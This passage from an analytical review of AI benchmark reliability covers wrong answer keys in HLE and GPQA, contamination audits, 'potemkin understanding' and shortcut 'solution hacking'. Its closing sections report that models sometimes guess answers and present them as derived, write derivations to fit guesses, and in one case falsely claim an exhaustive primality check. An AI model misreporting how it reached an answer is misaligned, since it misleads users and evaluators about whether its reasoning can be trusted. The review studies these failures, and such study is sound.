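| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The paper summarises the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the revised questions, though its text and table differ by up to about one point for some models. The wrong keys had lowered every model's score but hadn't changed the ranking, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. Alibaba's own model gained no more than its competitors.

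GPT-5.2 matched 14% of the original HLE keys and 52% of the corrected ones. Good prose does not explain the difference. Most HLE questions require a short exact answer, and a model that wrote well but knew nothing would be about as unlikely to match the corrected key as the original.

The models had also been confident about many of the answers that lost points. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the key had marked wrong.

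Part of the gain, however, comes from changes to the questions themselves. Zhai and colleagues rewrote some questions as well as their keys, for example by adding a missing condition or repairing the notation. In computer science, faulty notation or formatting accounted for 95% of the defects in question wording. If a model answers correctly only after such a repair, that is still evidence of knowledge, but it does not show that the model was right about the original question when the key was wrong. The published scores do not separate the effect of rewriting questions from the effect of correcting keys.

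### Could the result be circular?

AI models would be expected to match the corrected keys if AI models helped to write them, and Zhai and colleagues did use AI at several stages. They used the eight attempts per question to find cases where models disagreed with the key. In the repair stage, they gave a model the question, the key and earlier models' responses, and asked it for the correct answer. They used a second prompt to have a model choose among three candidate repairs or reject them all, and a third to have a model check the repaired question.

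Zhai and colleagues treated all of this, including agreement among models, as supporting evidence and left the final decisions to experts. But an expert may more readily accept an answer that several models give. If the expert accepts a wrong answer, the models that gave it will score higher because of their shared mistake.

The scores fit this worry. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions, which implies that the revised questions make up about 26% of the text-only exam. On the other 74%, this works out to scores of about 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, 40% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On the revised questions, they scored 49%, 52% and 43%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest of the three, therefore did almost twice as well on the revised questions as on the others, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from about 24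 points to 9.

Circular corrections would produce this pattern, because even a weak model tends to match a key copied from the models' common answer. The filter would also produce it. Some easy questions got into HLE only because their keys were wrong, and a weak model can answer them once someone corrects the keys. The other 74% also includes the questions that Zhai and colleagues classed as uncertain, some of which probably still have wrong keys. We cannot determine from the scores alone which explanation matters more.

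Circularity is unlikely to explain the whole gain. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions. If none of that gain reflected correct answers, at least 38% of the revised questions must have a new key that matches a wrong answer from GPT-5.2. Experts would have had to approve all of these wrong keys, mostly in mathematics and the sciences, where they could often check an answer by deriving it. Circularity could plausibly have inflated the gain by a smaller amount, perhaps several points.

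Anyone with the relevant training can also check some of the corrections without AI. The speculative decoding answer follows from one line of arithmetic. Another question's original key placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, in the reticular formation. The corrected key is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nuclei, as can be confirmed in any neuroanatomy textbook. The original key to one mathematics question was a formula, and working through small cases shows that it is wrong. But the researchers chose these examples for publication, so we cannot infer from them what share of the corrections would pass such a check.

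The organisers' own audits are the best evidence from people. The students solved questions in full, and the organisers still found a disagreement rate of 15.4%, though they had every reason to defend their exam. This confirms that many keys are doubtful, but not that the models were right, since the organisers did not report how often the models' answers agreed with the students'. Zhai and colleagues also do not report how often their two expert teams proposed the same correction, or how many corrections the experts reached before seeing an AI's answer.

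FrontierMath offers a different kind of evidence because AI was used to find its errors. To do that correctly, a system has to notice a failed solution or a missing condition in problems that specialists wrote and other specialists approved. Before the human review, Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid, and the share of faulty problems after that review was higher than the share the AI-assisted review had flagged. The totals do not show how many individual flags the reviewers upheld, and the 42% may include minor errors as well as fatal ones. Still, mathematicians can check a claimed error by following the argument, whether a person or an AI reported it, so circularity is a smaller problem here than in HLE.

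All of these audits may miss wrong keys when the models make the same mistake as the question writer. A wrong key attracts attention when strong models disagree with it, but an answer that matches the key looks normal. Audits that use AI to find suspicious questions will therefore find more of the errors that lower scores than of those that raise them.

Experts could avoid most of these problems by solving a random sample of questions without seeing the key or any model's answer. Where their answer differed from the key, researchers could count how often the models gave the experts' answer.

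### How high a score can go

Suppose a share *e* of an exam's keys is wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If it correctly answers a share *a* of the questions with correct keys, it will score *a*(1 − *e*), so even an accurate model cannot score above 1 − *e*.

| Exam | Estimated share of faulty questions | Highest score for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, organisers' audit | 15.4% | 84.6% |
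| HLE biology, chemistry and health, organisers' peer review | 18% | 82% |
| HLE chemistry and biology, FutureHouse | 29% | 71% |
| FrontierMath before correction, AI-assisted flags | about 33% | about 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on HLE. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and the model matched none of them, it got about 73% of the correctly keyed questions right. The true ceiling for correct answers is probably a little higher than 84.6%, because experts can dispute a question whose key is right. In HLE-Verified, models matched between 8% and 20% of the original keys on questions that needed revision. The organisers expect models to reach their exam's "noise ceiling" eventually, and plan to replace it with HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version.

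In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a "refined" set of 1,000 HLE questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The questions are split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis does not explain how the Center and Scale AI chose the questions or whether anyone rechecked the keys. It says models get one attempt at each question, without tools, and must write their own answer instead of picking an option.

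Claude Opus 5.5 leads on HLE-Diamond with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost seven points higher than it did on the full HLE, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored less than one point higher. Better answer keys and easier questions would both raise scores, while removing multiple-choice options would lower them. Without knowing how the HLE-Diamond questions were selected, we can't say how much each factor contributed.

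If models never match a wrong key, their scores also limit how many keys could be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, so at most 22% of those keys could be wrong. They scored 58% and 50% on the knowledge half, so many more of those keys could be wrong. Knowledge questions may be harder for these models, but their keys may also be wrong more often, since obscure facts are difficult for reviewers to check.

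The limit on wrong answer keys is much tighter for GPQA Diamond. GPT-6 Astra matched the answer key on about 191 of the 198 questions, so at most about seven keys can be wrong if it never matched a wrong key. In GPQA as a whole, a far larger share could be wrong. Experts' accuracy was 74% after discounting the mistakes they recognised in retrospect, and the other 26% is a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes they did not recognise. Diamond's stricter selection should have removed most of the faulty questions, but perhaps not all.

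If 5% of the Diamond questions, or ten, were faulty, a model that got all the others right would have to match at least three of the ten faulty keys to reach 191. Blind guessing among four options would achieve that nearly half the time. If 10% were faulty, the model would have to match at least 13 of 20 keys, which blind guessing would achieve about once in 5,000 tries.

An error rate of 10% could still be compatible with the score, because an accurate model would often choose the keyed option on some kinds of faulty question. The question may leave out an assumption that any specialist would supply. Two options may be defensible, with the question writer's choice the more obvious one. Or the question writer may have made a small numerical slip, so that the keyed option is wrong but still the closest to the right value. However, an accurate model would rarely match a faulty key on a short-answer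 exam that required an exact number.

When the answer key is plainly wrong and the right answer is among the other options, a model that reasons correctly will lose the point. A model that gives the keyed wrong answer to many such questions has probably seen the answers in its training data.

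## Are models using knowledge or repeating what they have seen?

A model that has memorised an exam's answer key will match it even where the key is wrong, so a high score alone can't rule out memorisation. Contamination, where exam questions appear in the training data, has probably raised some scores, but tests with reworded and translated questions suggest that remembering the exact wording explains only a small part of them. A model may also be able to recite a concept without being able to use it. Researchers found many such failures in models from 2024 and early 2025, although a model that can only recite will already fail questions that require a calculation.

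### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the exam questions is to search its training data. Most companies keep that data private, so outsiders usually search the web for pages that share long runs of words with a question. This misses paraphrases and translations. It can also overstate how much a model is repeating, because a page may be online without being in the training data, and a model does not memorize everything it was trained on.

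Another method tests whether the model has memorized the exam questions. The tester cuts off the end of a question, or hides a word or an answer option, and asks the model to supply the missing text. A model that reproduces unusual wording exactly has almost certainly seen it before. But some gaps are easy to fill without having seen the question, and a model that remembers only the answer may fail to complete the question.

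Testers can also reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls. This test won't detect a model that has learned the answer well enough to repeat it when the question is reworded. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the new wording may be harder to understand.

New or private questions avoid most of these problems, but only if they are as hard as the old ones. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of published scores on reasoning exams, reports that performance often drops when a harder exam appears. The added difficulty may explain the drop, or contamination may have inflated scores on the earlier exams.

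### An audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied all three methods to MMLU and six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and much of it is at undergraduate level or below. MMLU is older and more widely copied than the expert-level exams, so it is a likely place to find contamination.

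The researchers first searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They called a question contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. By this standard, 71 of the 513 questions (13.8%) were contaminated.

The figures for single subjects are much less reliable. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 88%.

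Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about four percentage points. They did not measure this effect but calculated it by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, which amounts to assuming that 40% of the correct answers to contaminated questions came from contamination.

The rewording test used about 100 other questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an indirect version that described the main people or things without naming them. For example, "Napoleon" might become "the French emperor defeated at Waterloo". The six models' average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

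The true drop is probably larger, since Reddy and Karmakar's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points. Almost all of their scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, or 16 questions per subject. The exceptions are GPT-4o's 58.8% and GPT-4o mini's 52.9% on the original questions, which are impossible with either 96 or 100 questions. The subject totals imply that these two models together got about 69% of the original questions and 54% of the indirect versions right. The apparent lack of a drop in GPT-4o's score after rewording may therefore be an error.

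Even a drop of 11.5 points can't be used to measure memorisation, because the model has the extra step of working out who or what an indirect description refers to. GPT-4o may also have made some questions ambiguous.

The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each, or about three of the 16 questions per model. Reddy and Karmakar argue that these drops match the subjects' high contamination. But the two MMLU subjects they used, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, are not among the fifteen where they found the most contamination. They did not include Philosophy, which had the highest rate, in the rewording test.

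For the memory test, Reddy and Karmakar used the same 513 questions. They hid one wrong option and asked each model to write it, then hid the longest meaningful word in the question and asked for that. They counted a question as memorised if the model supplied the exact word or at least half of the hidden option. On average, 72.5% of the questions met this criterion.

That figure is far too high to use as a contamination rate. The models supplied the exact hidden word 47% of the time, but a well-informed reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, which is very easy to beat. Wrong options are also partly predictable, since the options for a question often share words. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly 14% of the time, which is stronger evidence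 of memorization because few people could do that without having seen the question. To separate memory from good guessing, the researchers would have needed to run the same test on questions the models could not have seen.

DeepSeek-R1's results probably come from a fault in the testing. It got only 29% of the original questions right in the rewording test, close to blind guessing, and never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the ideas in MMLU without the exact words. But the model scores about 71% on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder, so it is more likely that its responses were misread.

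Contamination at the rate the web search found would make little difference to a score near the top of an exam. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. If GPT-6 Astra had memorised 14% of GPQA Diamond, its score of 96.3% would imply 95.7% accuracy on the other questions. If it had memorised half of the exam, its accuracy on the rest would be 92.6%. A much weaker model could reach the same score only by memorising most of the exam. With 90% memorised, accuracy on the rest would be 63%.

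### Newer, translated and reworded exams

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, tested four models on questions from Iran's 2024 and 2025 national entrance exams for doctoral programmes in electrical and computer engineering. They removed seven ambiguous questions, leaving 433 four-option questions, 171 of which included a figure. They translated every question from Persian into English and asked each model both versions in October 2025.

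| Model | Persian | English | Right in only one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 78.5% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 70.4% | 73.0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 71.1% | 17% |

The models scored high on fairly new, specialised questions, but they could have seen the answers. The exams and their official keys were public before the test, and the models were used through Perplexity, a search service, with its web access left on. The researchers treat the scores as upper bounds on what the models could do without looking anything up. Accuracy was about the same on the 2024 and 2025 exams, but that is weak evidence against memorisation because both were already public.

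The translations are better evidence. The researchers wrote the English versions themselves, so the models could not have memorised their wording. Models that relied on remembering or finding the Persian text should have scored lower in English, but none scored more than 0.3 points lower. However, the formulas and figures were identical in both versions, so a model might have recognised a question from those.

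All four models did worse on questions with figures, by 11 points for GPT-5 and 29 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This also suggests that the models were working out their answers, because a model that had memorized which option was marked correct would have had less trouble with a circuit diagram.

Each model's total scores were similar in the two languages, but each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each version only once, so we can't tell how much of this inconsistency comes from the language and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

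Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) tested rewording more directly in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* They gave 60 models 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. The exams had 1,171 questions in total and a pass mark of 65%. Only an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30.

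The sample exams are freely available online, so Ul Haq and Cabot checked whether these two models had memorised them. For each model, they took about 87 questions it had answered correctly and altered each in up to six ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding irrelevant sentences or changing the options. A certified software tester checked that the meaning stayed the same. Of the 515 altered questions, GPT-5 got 93.6% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 91.5%.

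The scores could only fall, since the models had answered all of the original questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky, so a model might have lost a few points even on the same questions unchanged. Rewording therefore probably caused only part of the 6 to 9 point drop. With synonyms, GPT-5 made only three mistakes and Gemini 3 Flash made eight.

However, this would not catch every kind of memorisation. In one question about feature phones, "the following statements" became "the given claims". A model that had memorised the original would probably still recognise the new version.

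*VeRA* provides the best available check for memorisation on expert-level exams. It used variants of the GPQA Diamond questions, and average scores were almost unchanged. Comparing scores on HLE's public and private questions could provide another check. Memorisation also probably doesn't explain success on FrontierMath, since nearly all of its problems are unpublished, although OpenAI has access to some of them.

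### Defining a concept and using it

A model could do well on questions it has never seen and still lack the understanding that a person with the same score would have. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams written for people work only because people misunderstand things in predictable ways.

A haiku is a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition, write incorrect haikus and reject correct ones, so a teacher can detect the mistake with a few questions. If a model can make mistakes that no person would make, it might answer those few questions correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

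Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns each text in *X* a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations people might hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions *S* such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on *S* must agree with it on all of *X*.

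A person who passes the keystone understands the concept. The same inference works for models if they can interpret the concept only in the ways people can. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to use each concept in three ways:

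- They classified examples, for instance by deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- They generated an example that met certain conditions, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
- They edited an example, for instance by filling a gap in a poem to make it a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they then made mistakes when using a concept they had defined correctly.

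| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper's own rates for classification are twice as high, with an overall rate of 0.55. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance. (The published version prints an overall rate of 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

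In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem, the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme.

### How strong is the evidence of potemkins?

Asking for a single definition is a weak test of understanding, even for people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions to pass exams. If people can define a concept without being able to use it, a correct definition doesn't prove that they understand it, and a model that fails in the same way is making a mistake that people also make.

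Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. Models that had defined the concept correctly met this standard in 19% of cases. When the researchers made the initial test stricter by also requiring four correct classifications, the figure rose to 40%.

They call this improvement modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 39% of the time. The improvement from 19% to 40% therefore suggests that a few questions about using a concept are considerably more informative than a definition.

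The study also did not give the tasks to people, although Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes in their examples. The lack of a human comparison matters most for the psychology questions, in which models had to identify biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists supplied the correct labels, but reasonable people could disagree about some of them. The LessWrong post's author makes similar criticisms but still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. The author also halves the paper's error rates for generating and editing, although the paper had not doubled them, so the post's figures of about 20% for those tasks are too low.

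Mancoridis and colleagues then ran two tests that need no human labels. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate conversation. The classification contradicted the original answer in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for o3-mini, which are reasoning models.

The other test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose and graded those, so that a model that approved everything would not look consistent. In 31% of cases overall, the model either rejected an answer it had given as correct or accepted one it had deliberately made wrong.

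The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test misses wrong answers that the model accepts. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. The answer was right, because the two share great-great-grandparents, so the mistake was in the grading.

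But a mistake doesn't always show a misunderstanding, since people who know what a third cousin is can still miscount generations. The deliberately wrong answers are another problem, because a model may write one that is too subtle to spot later, or accidentally write a correct one. This might explain why o3-mini almost never contradicted itself in the first test but did so 33% of the time in the second.

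The newest models with published rates are from early 2025. Reasoning models have low rates of self-contradiction, which suggests that the problem may have shrunk since then. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so we can't assume that better reasoning removes the problem.

These failures matter less for exams such as GPQA than the paper's argument might suggest. To answer the GPQA question about two quantum states, for example, a model has to apply the uncertainty principle to two particular lifetimes. A model that could only recite the principle would probably get the question wrong, so being unable to use a concept it can define would lower its score. The wider argument still applies, because a model could solve 198 such problems and still make strange mistakes on a different kind of task.

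### Following the rules of an invented language

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can go beyond the patterns in their training data. "Stochastic parrot" is a term from a 2021 paper for a system that strings words together based on how often they co-occur, without regard to meaning. The researchers described rules for invented languages and asked models to write in them, without any examples of correct answers. The rules called for text very unlike ordinary writing, so a model that relied only on familiar word patterns should fail.

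The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without its reasoning mode), collecting 50 responses per model for each rule. To check for contamination, they searched eight large training collections, including OLMo's, for 19 pieces of text from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

In one set of tasks, models wrote three kinds of story: an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, and a story in an invented language made from those pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was zero in the ordinary stories, 0.2% after it had seen the list, and 57% in the invented language, so it was not just repeating letters from the prompt. For Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, the share did not differ reliably between seeing the pairs and having to use them.

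In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb, with the ending "-qw", next to each main verb. Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, but all of the models chose less similar pairs when the instructions said the added verb should be unrelated to the main verb.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, which used "-jx" for the past. A model that copied the ending would turn the past tense into the future. The models also had to apply about a dozen other rules on word order, family relationships and vocabulary. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random text did, and some responses matched it exactly.

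A second translation task used mostly numbers and punctuation marks, and its correct answer contained none of the characters in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median response scored 0.65 for Qwen3 in reasoning mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes act on the meaning of an instruction even when familiar patterns would lead to a different response. They do not claim that models understand language as people do. The exact translations are the strongest evidence, because an answer that satisfies 15 or more unfamiliar rules is very unlikely to come from copying or common word sequences.

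These results are compatible with the evidence of potemkins, because Zimmerman and colleagues needed only some clear successes to make their case, while Mancoridis and colleagues counted failures. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, could follow the rules of a language it had never seen and also fail to complete a simple rhyme.

Zimmerman and colleagues are nevertheless sceptical of exam scores. The same models do well on standard exams (Qwen3's reported GPQA score is 68.4% in reasoning mode), but most struggled with the harder invented languages. The researchers think the most likely reason is that some exams lack construct validity, so a model can pass without the ability the exam is supposed to measure.

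The invented languages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model can know a good deal of physics and still have trouble writing sentences in numbers and punctuation marks. The researchers themselves suggest that these tasks are hard partly because models process text in familiar fragments, which the invented languages break up. They also cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study in which models did worse on modified versions of school mathematics problems. That study is more relevant to whether exams measure what they are meant to measure, because the modified problems test the same mathematics.

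## Do correct answers rest on sound reasoning?

A model can answer a new question correctly without doing the reasoning that the question's author wanted to test. The strongest models probably take such shortcuts in a noticeable minority of their correct answers to hard science questions, although the estimates are rough. In early 2025, models did very badly when mathematicians graded their full proofs, but the best system now proves most of the unpublished results that researchers give it.

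### What counts as a shortcut

*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), studies shortcut solutions, which they call "solution hacking". In their definition, each question has a reference answer, a reasoning ability it should test, and a set of methods that experts accept as ways of using that ability. A solution is a shortcut if its final answer is correct but it uses a method outside that set at an essential step.

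Applying the definition means asking whether the shortcut replaces a step the question is meant to test, whether it avoids the ability being tested or merely uses it in an unusual way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer independently. A model is allowed to cite a standard theorem, solve the problem differently from the reference solution, or rule out options in a multiple-choice question, but not to guess a formula and check it on a few cases.

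One problem was to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model gave 2*m*² − 2*m* + 2 as the maximum for 2*m* points, checked this formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted *m* = 519. It gave no argument that a longer tour was impossible. In a chemistry question, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It tried thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage matched and stopped, without calculating the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

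The paper's main example is less convincing. The question gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to make it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, checked which odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 were prime, and multiplied runs of those primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a numerical search replaced a derivation from number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is the only correct one. A mathematician with a computer might solve the problem the same way. Whether the search is a shortcut depends on what the question was meant to test, and experts can disagree about that.

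### How often models take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from HLE and from olympiad-level sources. Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 of them blind, one specialist per solution, and later rechecked their own labels. They found shortcuts in 46% of the solutions in mathematics, 27% in physics and 33% in chemistry.

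The researchers then built an AI judge from the same three models. Each model reads the question and the written solution, but not the reference answer, and votes on whether the solution takes a shortcut. Two votes are enough to flag it. No model votes on its own solutions, so in those cases the other two must agree.

The judge flagged as shortcut solutions 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to HLE questions. The contest and HLE rates come from 3,528 solutions by eleven models. These include wrong answers, which cannot be shortcut solutions under the paper's definition. They also include solutions by weak models such as GPT-4.1, while only strong models took the textbook problems. Among the strongest versions from each model family, the rates are 2.2% for textbook problems, 16.1% for contest problems and 26.3% for HLE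 questions.

Difficulty is probably not the only cause. The rate was 16% on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, but 42% on HLE's mathematics questions. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula.

Derivation-adjusted accuracy shows how shortcuts affect a model's score by leaving out the correct answers that the judge flagged. If a model's accuracy is *a* and the judge flags a share *h* of its correct answers, the adjusted score is *a*(1 − *h*). GPT-5.5 got 48.1% right and the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its adjusted score is 48.1 × 0.79, or 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 44.0% right, but the judge flagged only 8.2% of those answers, so its adjusted score is higher, at 40.4%.

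The table shows six of the eleven models. The last two columns follow from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Flagged solutions that were right | Other solutions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% | 46% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% | 26% | 47% |
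| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Gemini is one of the three judges, so flagging its solutions required both of the others, while any two of the three could flag GPT-5.5's. On a sample of 300 solutions, at least two judges flagged 29.5% and all three flagged 22.0%, so the stricter rule would remove at most about a quarter of the flags. Restoring that many flags would lower Gemini's adjusted score to about 39.2%, still above GPT-5.5's. But each model answered only about 320 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly three points, which is larger than the 2.4-point gap between them.

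A correct answer reached by a shortcut is still accurate, but shortcuts make the exam a less valid test of scientific reasoning. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, solutions flagged for shortcuts were right about as often as the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were right only about half as often.

### Are the reported rates lower bounds?

The judge agreed with the experts on 75% of the labelled solutions, only modestly better than the 65% it would have got by never flagging anything. It missed 40 of the 103 solutions that experts called shortcuts (39%) and flagged 32 of the 190 that they called clean (17%). Because misses outnumbered false flags, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds.

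That conclusion depends on the true rate. If the true rate is *p* and the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, the judge will flag a share of 0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*), which is an undercount only when *p* is above about 30%. If the true rate were 10%, the judge would flag 21%.

The judge's error rates clearly vary. It flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and 12.3% of Kimi K3's solutions, which would be impossible if it always flagged 17% of clean solutions. It must wrongly flag clean solutions less often in those cases, but we cannot estimate from the 300 labelled solutions how many shortcuts it misses there.

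The researchers wanted enough shortcuts for the experts to study, so they used an early version of the judge to choose the 300 solutions, taking 107 that it had flagged and 193 that it had passed. This gave flagged solutions a larger share of the sample than they have among ordinary solutions. As a result, in ordinary use the judge probably misses more than 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flags fewer than 17% of clean solutions. Both differences make an undercount more likely, so the selection strengthens the paper's case.

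Ren and colleagues also corrected for the selection directly. They calculated how often experts confirmed the early judge's flags, and how often experts found a shortcut in a solution it had passed. Neither share depends on how many flagged or passed solutions the researchers picked. They then weighted the two shares by how often the early judge flagged or passed solutions in the full collection. For the three models that wrote the labelled solutions, the correction raised the estimated rate of shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. With the paper's average shares for each subject, the estimates rise less in mathematics and chemistry, to about 33% in both.

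This is fairly good evidence of an undercount for those three models on hard questions, but not for every model. The judge flagged 60% of GPT-4.1's solutions, and the same kind of correction, using the averages for all subjects, would lower that to about 46%. The evidence also doesn't show whether the adjusted scores are too high or too low, because those scores depend on errors among correct answers, and the published error rates combine right and wrong answers.

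### Reasoning that the judge cannot see

The judge reads only the model's written solution, which may omit much of the reasoning behind it. A model could derive a formula properly but present it as a known result, and the judge would mistake this for a guess. A model could also guess an answer and then write a derivation to fit it.

In the second case, fluency can raise the adjusted score. Ren and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the early judge tended to check whether a text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had carried out the decisive steps. In one solution, a model claimed to have shown by exhaustive testing that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

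A solution without shortcuts can also contain ordinary mistakes. The researchers had an AI check the individual steps of 117 correct solutions that took no shortcut, and it flagged at least one step in 53% of them, though some of those flags may be wrong. It flagged nothing in 15% of 109 correct solutions that did take a shortcut, since a model can use a search as a shortcut and carry out every step of it correctly.

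### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If models take shortcuts only on questions they could solve properly, they should still reach the same answers when told to derive them. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 336 contest and HLE questions. They wrote four sets of instructions, each of which allowed the model to decline a question it could not solve rigorously. The strictest set required the model to name its method in advance, use only that method, and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

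| Instructions | Accuracy | Solutions flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 10.5% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Prove that the answer is the only one possible | 37.6% | 9.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| No credit for shortcuts, but exhaustive search allowed | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
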